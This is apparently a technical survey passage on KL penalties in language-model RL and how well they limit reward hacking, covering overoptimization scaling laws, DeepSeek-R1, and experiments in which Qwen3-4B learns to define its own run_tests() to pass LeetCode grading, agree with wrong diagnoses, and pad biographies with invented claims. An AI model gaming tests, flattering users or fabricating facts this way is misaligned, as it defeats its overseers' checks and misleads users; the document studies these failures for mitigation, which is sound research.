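Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence between error and true quality is the less plausible assumption. OpenAI researchers had earlier found that true quality falls when training pushes a learned reward too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens even with light tails because errors and true quality are related. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Even with a very high selection threshold, the average true quality of the selected responses never gets far beyond one standard deviation above average.

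El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion about tails independently, and they distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the independence assumption. They model optimisation as selecting responses whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of proxy reward brings

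(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true reward. This is always positive if the true reward varies more than the error does. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, it is 0.67. But with b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so a large error that is worst where quality is low can make optimisation harmful even when the tails are light.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which low-quality responses tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the true reward towards its minimum. With one choice of settings, the true reward averages 1 before selection and about 0.0001 among responses that score above 100.

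A reader of *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, the forum version of the paper, objected that true reward may have tails as heavy as the error's, and that one can predict almost nothing unless reward and error are independent. The objection is right about the theory, since the outcome depends on which tail is heavier and on how true reward and error are related. The reply was that everything then depends on how good the most overrated responses are, and that there is little reason to expect them to be good.

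### The gap between a model and the people it imitates

All of these limits measure distance from the reference model, which only approximates human behaviour. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1% because the training data can't rule it out. Training minimises the KL from the people to the model, which is only 0.01 nats here. A policy allowed to move 0.1 nats from the model can take that action 8% of the time. The KL from that policy to the people is infinite, because people never take the action.

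Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could explain the behaviour seen so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that fits the past, there is another that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and then starts maximising the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can therefore wait for the event and pursue the reward from then on with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

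The proof assumes an imitator that nobody can build and a policy able to find a near-optimal strategy. Its conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for an agent that could take control of its own reward.

Their experiment tests part of the argument. A policy built on the Mixtral language model played a teacher, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty either had little effect or kept the policy from learning, so the researchers designed a network whose KL could not exceed a set budget for each 256-token conversation.

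The teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, empty replies added little KL divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to the continuation of a pattern. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were just as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

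Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, and conclude that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Their doubt is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which may well include badly formatted transcripts. The experiment is better evidence that a simple behaviour can continue through a long text after a single increase in KL, which is a good reason to limit KL per response instead of per token.

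One proposed alternative to the usual reference model gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of people's behavior gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a limit on KL divergence from this reference limits divergence from people's actual behavior at least as strictly. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this reference for a language model.

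### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary cases. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people do. When the controlled cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

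Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward, with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's samples, minus 1. Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8. If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.40. If the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound falls to −0.13, so the theorem no longer rules out a drop in true reward.

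KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² rises much faster when a rare event becomes common. For an event that starts at one in a million:

| Raised to | KL (nats) | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

This largely fixes the problem in the Pareto example. All three of those policies have a χ² of about 100, so choosing rarer and more extreme responses no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. (With an index below 2 it still would, but the variance is then infinite and the correlation undefined.) But χ² penalizes a correct solution just as heavily when the reference rarely finds it.

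Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each state instead of comparing their actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose led to dangerous glucose levels. The choice of comparison matters for an agent whose actions change its surroundings, but not for a chatbot that writes a single response.

Their language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward:

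| Training | True reward (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 16.37 | – |
| No regularisation | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse, and the difference between them is small compared with the variation among the KL runs. The figures also come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. In the insulin simulation, comparing states as well as actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

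Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the true gain for the worst reward that has the assumed correlation. In the example with r = 0.9, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.40 to 0.46, but the guarantee still becomes positive at the same point. They also found that the original method visited states the base policy never reached, where the theorem's guarantee does not hold, because the network that estimates the divergence had received too little training. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits in some environments. The correlation remains a guess, because measuring it requires the true reward.

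### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a reward of 0 or 1, no response can score 1,000, but some of the more hopeful results lose their assumptions too.

| Result | With 0/1 rewards |
| --- | --- |
| Limit on rare events | Still holds, because it doesn't involve the reward |
| Unlimited proxy gain at tiny KL | Impossible, because the gain is at most 1 |
| Rising true reward under light-tailed, independent error | No longer follows, because the true reward has an upper limit and a wrongly accepted response has an error of 1 only where the true reward is 0 |
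| Imitator argument | Still holds, because the proof already assumes a reward between 0 and 1 |
| Correlated proxies | Still holds, but the correlation may be tiny on hard prompts |

Under the reference model, the correlation between passing the tests and solving the problem honestly is above 0.999 on the easy coding problem from earlier, but only 0.03 on the hard one. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy cheats in nearly all its responses to the hard problem. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not count this as reward hacking, because honest solutions also become more common and the true reward rises. Like the KL penalty, a χ² penalty would not change the odds of cheating versus solving the problem honestly, because it treats equally rewarded responses alike.

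Combining prompts hides the problem further. When all passing responses earn the same reward, the share of exploits among them stays fixed on each prompt, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also proves, but the share over all prompts can change. If half the prompts are like the easy problem and half like the hard one, the overall correlation is 0.997, and about 0.5% of the reference's passing programs cheat. At the optimum, about 50% of the policy's passing programs cheat, because the policy passes the hard problems as often as the easy ones.

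## Judging the penalty where a learned model gives the reward

The theoretical limits do not determine how far a policy can drift before a real reward model stops being a useful guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work starts from their experiments. They also varied the KL penalty and found that it improved the true score no more than stopping training early would have.

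### A large reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality through many training runs would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and called its output the gold score. They used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Finally, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, recording the gold score alongside the proxy's but not using it in the optimisation.

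They optimised both by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response kept from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The response kept from 100 samples was about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The curves average over many questions because scores on a single question are erratic. With 30,000 samples, the gold score for this riddle was back up to 0.55.

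Best-of-n is a useful comparison because its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula. A response that outscores a share u of the starting policy's responses becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The ceiling on KL is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

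### Where the true score peaks

The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted to each proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β is the penalty strength here.) The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average in standard deviations, followed these curves:

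Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, a − b × log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

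The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so the example below uses round numbers that give peaks of similar height:

| | Best-of-n (a = 0.6, b = 0.12) | Reinforcement learning (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.3 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

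Reinforcement learning uses about nine times as much KL here for the same improvement. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert puts the factor at about ten in the real experiments. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised. A KL of 10 nats is well past the peak in the first column and well short of it in the second.

In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score at x times the peak's distance is x × (1 − log x) times its maximum, whatever a and b are. A run that stops at half the peak's distance, which is a quarter of the KL, therefore keeps 85% of the best possible gain. A run that goes to twice the distance, or four times the KL, keeps only 61%. Because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, training for twice the optimal number of steps loses more of the gain than training for half that number.

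The position of the peak depends heavily on b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 55 nats to 245 and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25. A KL budget that was safe with one reward model may therefore be far too large with a slightly worse one. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

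Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 samples, then ran 60,000 and found that the prediction held. They chose the reinforcement learning curve after seeing all the data, so it did not face the same test. It also can't be right for very small KL, where its slope approaches infinity.

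### The penalty as early stopping

All these reinforcement learning runs had β set to zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with several penalty strengths, using a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner. But when they plotted the gold score against the KL, the curves for all the penalty strengths overlapped. A penalised run that settled at a given KL had the same gold score as an unpenalised run passing through that KL.

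At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. This is consistent with the theory that the reward-tilted reference has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL. A penalty seems to bring the policy closer to that optimum, but in this experiment the extra proxy reward was all error. In replies under leogao's forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the researchers guessed that penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same KL and that something odd happens in the extra steps.

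A penalty can still be a convenient way to stop. Gao and colleagues report that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. If it equals c × d, a penalised run maximises c × d − β × d², which puts the end point at d = c/(2β). Halving β therefore quadruples the final KL. With c = 0.4 and the gold curve from the example:

| β | KL where the run settles | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
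| 0.08 | 6 nats | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.04 | 25 nats | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100 nats | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 400 nats | 8.0 | 0.01 |

The second and third rows have the same gold score, one before the peak and one after it. Halving β once more removes the whole gain in gold score, although the proxy score doubles again. At β = 0.001 the run would settle at 40,000 nats, so in practice the number of training steps would determine how far the policy went.

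Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. In the forum replies, they said they had judged the overlap from the plotted curves and were less confident in this result than in the others. They had seen other hyperparameters that did not produce it, but had also seen it again in other environments.

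PPO's clipping also complicates the comparison because it limits each update, so even the "unpenalised" runs drifted more slowly than they would have with no restraint. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. They also put the penalty in the reward. GRPO's published penalty has a different gradient, so a GRPO run with the penalty may not follow the same gold curve as one without it.

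The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* adds that using a gold model gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Both are neural networks of the same family, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what people want.

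### What later studies add

The hump appears even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO, IPO and SLiC, which train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each method also has a β that sets how strongly training holds the policy to a reference model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

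As β fell and the KL grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The exception was the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline.

A strong penalty also changed what the models learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response better predicted the change in its log-probability in small models and in models held to a small KL. They suggest that such models rely more on simple features such as length. If so, a strict penalty may limit reward hacking overall while favouring the crudest kind. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the hump.

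The amount of preference data also affects how much drift is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ:

true gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the bracket is the square-root limit from the theory of KL budgets. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data can't guide the policy to a better response than the best relevant one among them. Once K exceeds the second term, a larger budget cannot raise the limit on the true gain, but the policy can still drift further toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

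The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons increase it by only about 2.3 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by 37% if every response is relevant.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses from a fixed policy for each of 128 test prompts. They applied best-of-n to these responses with various n, and also reweighted them by exp(r/β) with various β, which approximates the optimum of the penalised objective. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score over all settings. With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, this peak closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse (0.571). The pattern was much the same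 under reweighting, and it held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

This sweep shows how the ideal penalised policy behaves, because nothing in it depends on a training algorithm. That also limits its use as advice for GRPO. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't adopt their budgets in nats. A reward model trained on little data should still call for a stronger penalty or an earlier stop.

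Neither study tests the early-stopping result directly. Rafailov and colleagues' methods don't sample from the policy during training, and reweighting a fixed set of responses involves no training steps that could be stopped early. Some findings may only seem to contradict the early-stopping result. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' KL penalty prevented a collapse in true reward, but their unregularised policy may have been trained past its peak. We can't tell from two final scores whether an earlier checkpoint of that policy would have matched the penalised one.

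Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) accept in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the KL penalty reduces reward hacking, but argue that penalising individual tokens restricts the policy too much. The overlapping curves fit this criticism, since they suggest that the penalty slows both useful and harmful changes.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the helpfulness reward

A large GRPO run also had this problem. In the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used rules to score reasoning tasks and reward models to score general requests. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses to keep the reward model from favouring answers just because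 they were long.

These precautions were not enough. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, and describes this as reward hacking. DeepSeek's remedy was to use the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, which is a form of early stopping applied to one part of the reward. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had found them easy to hack in large-scale training.

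The penalty was probably very weak in that run. The first stage used a β of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of the first stage's settings, but the description of the hacking does not include either value. If both values applied, the case shows that a weak penalty with a moving reference does not prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward, as the theory predicts.

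DeepSeek reported no run with another β or a fixed reference, and did not plot the scores against KL, so this result does not show that a stronger penalty would have failed. A β of 0.04 might have kept the programming ability, or it might only have delayed the decline while also slowing the gain in helpfulness.

It is also uncertain how much of the decline was reward hacking. Codeforces measures programming, while the reward model scored helpfulness on non-reasoning prompts. Even with a perfect reward, a policy could become more helpful on those prompts and still forget some programming. To separate the two explanations, DeepSeek would have needed people to rate the helpfulness of the later responses. Falling ratings would indicate hacking, and rising ratings forgetting. Training for fewer steps is a reasonable remedy in either case.

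### Comparing runs at equal KL

A developer can find out whether a penalty does more than stop a run early. The test needs at least two runs that differ only in β, one of them with β at zero:

1. Save checkpoints throughout each run, including many from the early part of the unpenalised one.
2. Generate responses from every checkpoint to the same prompts, none of which were used in training.
3. Measure the KL per response from the original model, even if the run has replaced its reference. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over whole responses is enough.
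4. Score the responses with the proxy and with a held-out measure of true quality.
5. Plot both scores against the square root of the KL, and compare the runs where their KL is equal.

If the held-out curves overlap, the penalty acts like early stopping. If the penalised curve is higher, the penalty protects in a way that early stopping would not. If the penalised curve is lower, the penalty does harm, perhaps because of the extra steps.

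Comparing only final checkpoints can make the penalty look more useful than it is. Suppose both runs follow the gold curve from the example, and the penalised run settles at 20 nats while the unpenalised one ends at 200. Their final gold scores are 0.67 and 0.50. But the unpenalised run also scored 0.67 when it passed 20 nats, so the developer could have got the same score without the penalty by keeping that checkpoint.

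Detecting a difference as small as 0.05 in the held-out score takes about 3,000 responses from each checkpoint, if the score has a standard deviation of 1 and the samples are independent. Each setting also needs several random seeds. Using the held-out score to choose the best of many checkpoints slightly inflates the chosen checkpoint's score, so the developer also needs to check that checkpoint on fresh prompts.

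The hardest part is finding a good held-out score. Lambert describes a method from Anthropic, which split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It optimised the policy against one model and used the other only for testing. When the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. But both models learned from the same kind of labels, so exploiting the labelers' habits raises both scores.

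| Held-out score | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second reward model trained on separate labels from the same source | Quirks of one model or one half of the data | Habits that the labelers share |
| A much larger reward model or an LLM judge | Weaknesses of a small reward model | Mistakes that language models have in common |
| New ratings by people | Responses that only a model would like | Responses that please people but do not help them |

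The last gap can be serious. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said, and soon withdrew it. According to Lambert, the training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. An equal-KL plot with user preference as the held-out score would probably have shown no problem either.

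A reward model's accuracy on stored preference pairs can't replace a check of the policy's own responses, because stored pairs don't include the unusual responses that a policy produces after it has drifted. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, however, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's accuracy at ranking stored pairs and the quality of the summaries it wrote.

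Best-of-n sampling takes little compute and can reveal a faulty reward model before any training. The developer samples a few hundred responses per prompt from the reference model, picks the response the reward model scores highest among 10, 100 and more, and checks the held-out score of each pick. If the held-out score is lower at 100 samples than at 10, the reward model fails within 4 nats of the reference and needs repair before anyone tunes β.

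Miao and colleagues' outlier test can help decide when to stop training. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers. They fit a normal distribution to the lists for responses from the model before reinforcement learning, then flag a later response if less than 1% of that distribution is at least as unusual. Most responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers, so a growing share of flagged responses is a reason to read some of them and consider stopping. The test can miss an exploit whose list of numbers is typical, and it may flag a useful new style of answer.

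## Judging the penalty where tests or judges can be cheated

Developers who train on verifiable rewards often drop the KL penalty because a program, unlike a reward model, is as reliable on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. But if the program has a loophole, an exploit earns the full reward from the first time the policy produces it. Several groups have trained models against graders with known loopholes, and one compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO using a much stronger KL penalty.

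### A coding task whose tests the model can replace

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Before training, it solved about 20% of them. Each problem ends with a note that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model defines its own `run_tests()` in its answer, Python runs that version instead of the real tests, and even an empty function passes. The reward is 3 for passing plus 0.5 for code that compiles, so a cheating program earns as much as a correct one. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones.

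The group released a first version of this environment in December 2025. Before training, the model replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. It learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 GRPO steps in every observed run. After 200 steps, it cheated in 79% of its responses to test problems, even though those problems used other names for the function. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway, which earned no extra reward.

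Each training step uses 16 responses to each of 16 problems, so even at a starting rate of 0.09%, the policy tries to replace the tests about once every four steps, or some 20 times in the first 90 steps. An attempt that is the only response in its group to pass gets the largest possible advantage.

The 2026 runs used a KL penalty with β at 0.001 and lasted 400 steps. All ten runs with no other safeguard ended up hacking. The theory predicts this, since the break-even formula gives a β of about 0.14 for an exploit with a starting rate of 0.09%. The result is good evidence that a penalty as weak as R1-Zero's does not protect a flawed checker, but it does not show what a stronger penalty would do.

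### When a judge gives the reward

Wong and colleagues kept β at 0.001 in two other environments, where language models do the scoring. In the first, Qwen3-4B answers patients' medical questions. Each question comes with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A response earns 1 if the judge finds it consistent with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. This scoring imitates a judge biased towards pleasing answers.

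The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions, although a correct diagnosis would have earned twice as much. According to the formula for the best policy, the model should usually give the correct diagnosis wherever the reference gives it at all often, because even at a β of 0.04, an extra 0.5 points multiplies its odds by about 270,000. But the formula treats each prompt separately. Diagnosing correctly takes different medical knowledge for each patient, while agreeing is a single rule that works on every question, so the model can probably learn it much faster. A real run can therefore end in reward hacking even when the objective favours honesty.

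In the second environment, the model writes short biographies of famous people. The reward adds up scores for detail (the number of checkable claims, with full marks for 15), for the share of those claims that a Wikipedia text supports, and for quality. The loophole is simply a double weight on detail. These are the average scores on test prompts:

| | Detail | Share of claims supported | Quality |
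| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With the double weight, the model filled its biographies with invented dates, places and awards, and only about one claim in nine had any support. This exploit earned a higher reward than the kind of honest answer the model could already write, so a larger β, which Wong and colleagues did not try, might have changed the outcome.

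### Raising β to 0.05

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did try a stronger penalty in the LeetCode environment. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 updates, again with 16 responses to each of 16 problems, under a system prompt that describes the model as an expert Python programmer. They then tested it with that prompt, with no system prompt, with a generic prompt about being a helpful assistant, and with one that forbids reward hacking.

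Under the training prompt, the model trained with standard GRPO cheated in 49.8% of its responses and solved 45.4% of the problems. It failed without cheating in fewer than 5% of its responses, so it cheated on nearly everything it couldn't solve. The earlier calculation for the hard coding problem shows the same pattern. The model cheated in 53.6% of its responses when the prompt forbade reward hacking, so forbidding it did not help.

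With an ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.05, the model didn't cheat under any of the four prompts, but it also learned little. Its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt and rose by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 4.5 for standard GRPO.

The size of this loss in accuracy is uncertain. Under the training prompt, standard GRPO was 4.7 points more accurate than GRPO with the penalty, but the standard runs varied in accuracy with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. It is also unclear whether the standard runs had any penalty. Zhao and colleagues call them unregularised, but also describe the comparison as "increasing the weight" of the KL term. If the standard runs kept a β of around 0.001, a penalty that small would have had little effect.

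Zhao and colleagues tested the ordinary penalty only at 0.05, and none of those runs hacked. Wong and colleagues used 0.001, fifty times smaller, and every run hacked. A value in between might stop the cheating for the length of a run and still let the model learn, but neither group looked for one.

### The same kind of penalty under another prompt

Zhao and colleagues' own method, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), also uses the reverse KL but measures it on different prompts. An ordinary penalty compares the policy with the reference on the training prompt, where the policy is supposed to change. PPR instead removes the system prompt, has the policy respond to the problems, and penalises divergence from the initial model only on those responses.

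A persona is the character a model takes on under a given prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose that all of a model's personas share a default one, the assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. On their account, if training changes the default persona, the new behaviour spreads to other prompts. Holding the default in place should therefore keep a bad habit from spreading, while still letting the model improve at the task.

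| Training | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, prompt that forbids it | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, prompt that forbids hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with β = 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO with PPR | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 44.9% |

With its weight also set to 0.05, PPR was about as accurate as standard GRPO and almost never cheated. In a separate sweep of weights from 0.01 to 1, with three seeds for each value, even the smallest weight kept cheating to 0.7% or less under the four prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. The model trained with the smallest weight still cheated 7.6% of the time when a prompt explained the loophole and told the model to use it.

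PPR's success is hard to explain from its objective, which does nothing to discourage cheating under the training prompt. A model that always cheats under the training prompt, but behaves exactly like the initial model without that prompt, would earn the maximum reward and incur no penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR makes cheating rarer in all contexts, so GRPO has fewer chances to sample and reinforce it.

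The supervised fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate ready-made examples of cheating, so it did not have to discover the exploit. A similar penalty, based on the forward KL, cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. Under the training prompt, the rate was 74.2% with the penalty and 69.0% without it. When the model had plenty of examples, the penalty largely confined cheating to the training prompt but did not stop it there. A GRPO run that produced enough successful exploits might have the same result.

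### Slower or prevented?

There is a similar doubt about whether the ordinary penalty would prevent cheating in a longer run. Moving from a 0.09% cheating rate to constant cheating adds 7 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.05 the penalty for this is 0.35 points, if passing earns 1 point, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. On a problem where nothing else earns a reward, the model therefore gains more from cheating than it loses to the penalty. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formula for the published penalty, the exploit's final share is above 99%. If the theory is right, the runs at β = 0.05 were free of cheating because they stopped early.

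The flat accuracy is further evidence that the policy had not moved far in any direction. At this β, the best policy would also solve nearly every training problem that the initial model solved even 1% of the time. Some of that improvement should carry over to test problems, but test accuracy barely rose.

Still, the penalty did more than keep the policy from sampling the exploit. If the policy kept its initial rate of 0.09%, it tried to replace the tests about 46 times over the 200 updates, twice as many times as the weakly penalised policy needed to learn the habit. Something cancelled the reinforcement from those attempts. The KL term acts on all 256 responses at every update, so it may have undone each small step towards cheating before the policy sampled the exploit again. The formulas leave out this effect because they treat each prompt separately. It could suppress an exploit for a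 long time, but several attempts close together might overcome it.

#### How much a clean result proves

The percentages in the persona study are consistent with three runs of 150 test problems each, so PPR's 0.2% is probably one response out of 450. Even finding no cheating in 450 responses doesn't rule out that it will become common with more training. Suppose the odds of cheating start at 0.09% and their logarithm rises by 0.005 at every update. Cheating would reach 50% after 1,400 updates, but only 0.24% after 200, when a test of 450 responses would have a one in three chance of finding no cases. Real exploits tend to spread slowly while rare and then suddenly, which makes an early test even less informative.

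The number of runs matters more than the number of responses, because the model in a given run usually either finds an exploit or doesn't. If 63% of runs with a given setting ended in hacking, there would still be a 5% chance that none of three runs did.

The runs were also short. In 200 updates the policy produced 51,200 responses, about a hundredth as many as in R1-Zero's training. A penalty that delays an exploit tenfold would look like complete prevention in runs this short, but would make little difference in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

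In practice, the penalty only has to delay cheating until the run ends. But stopping early can also avoid it. In the December 2025 runs, cheating took 80 to 100 steps to appear, so a checkpoint from step 60 would probably have been free of cheating without a stronger penalty. If that checkpoint had gained more than 0.8 points of accuracy, it would have been the better model. Zhao and colleagues compare the models only after all 200 updates, so the early-stopping result that Gao and colleagues found for reward models may well hold here too.

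#### Easier problems as a comparison

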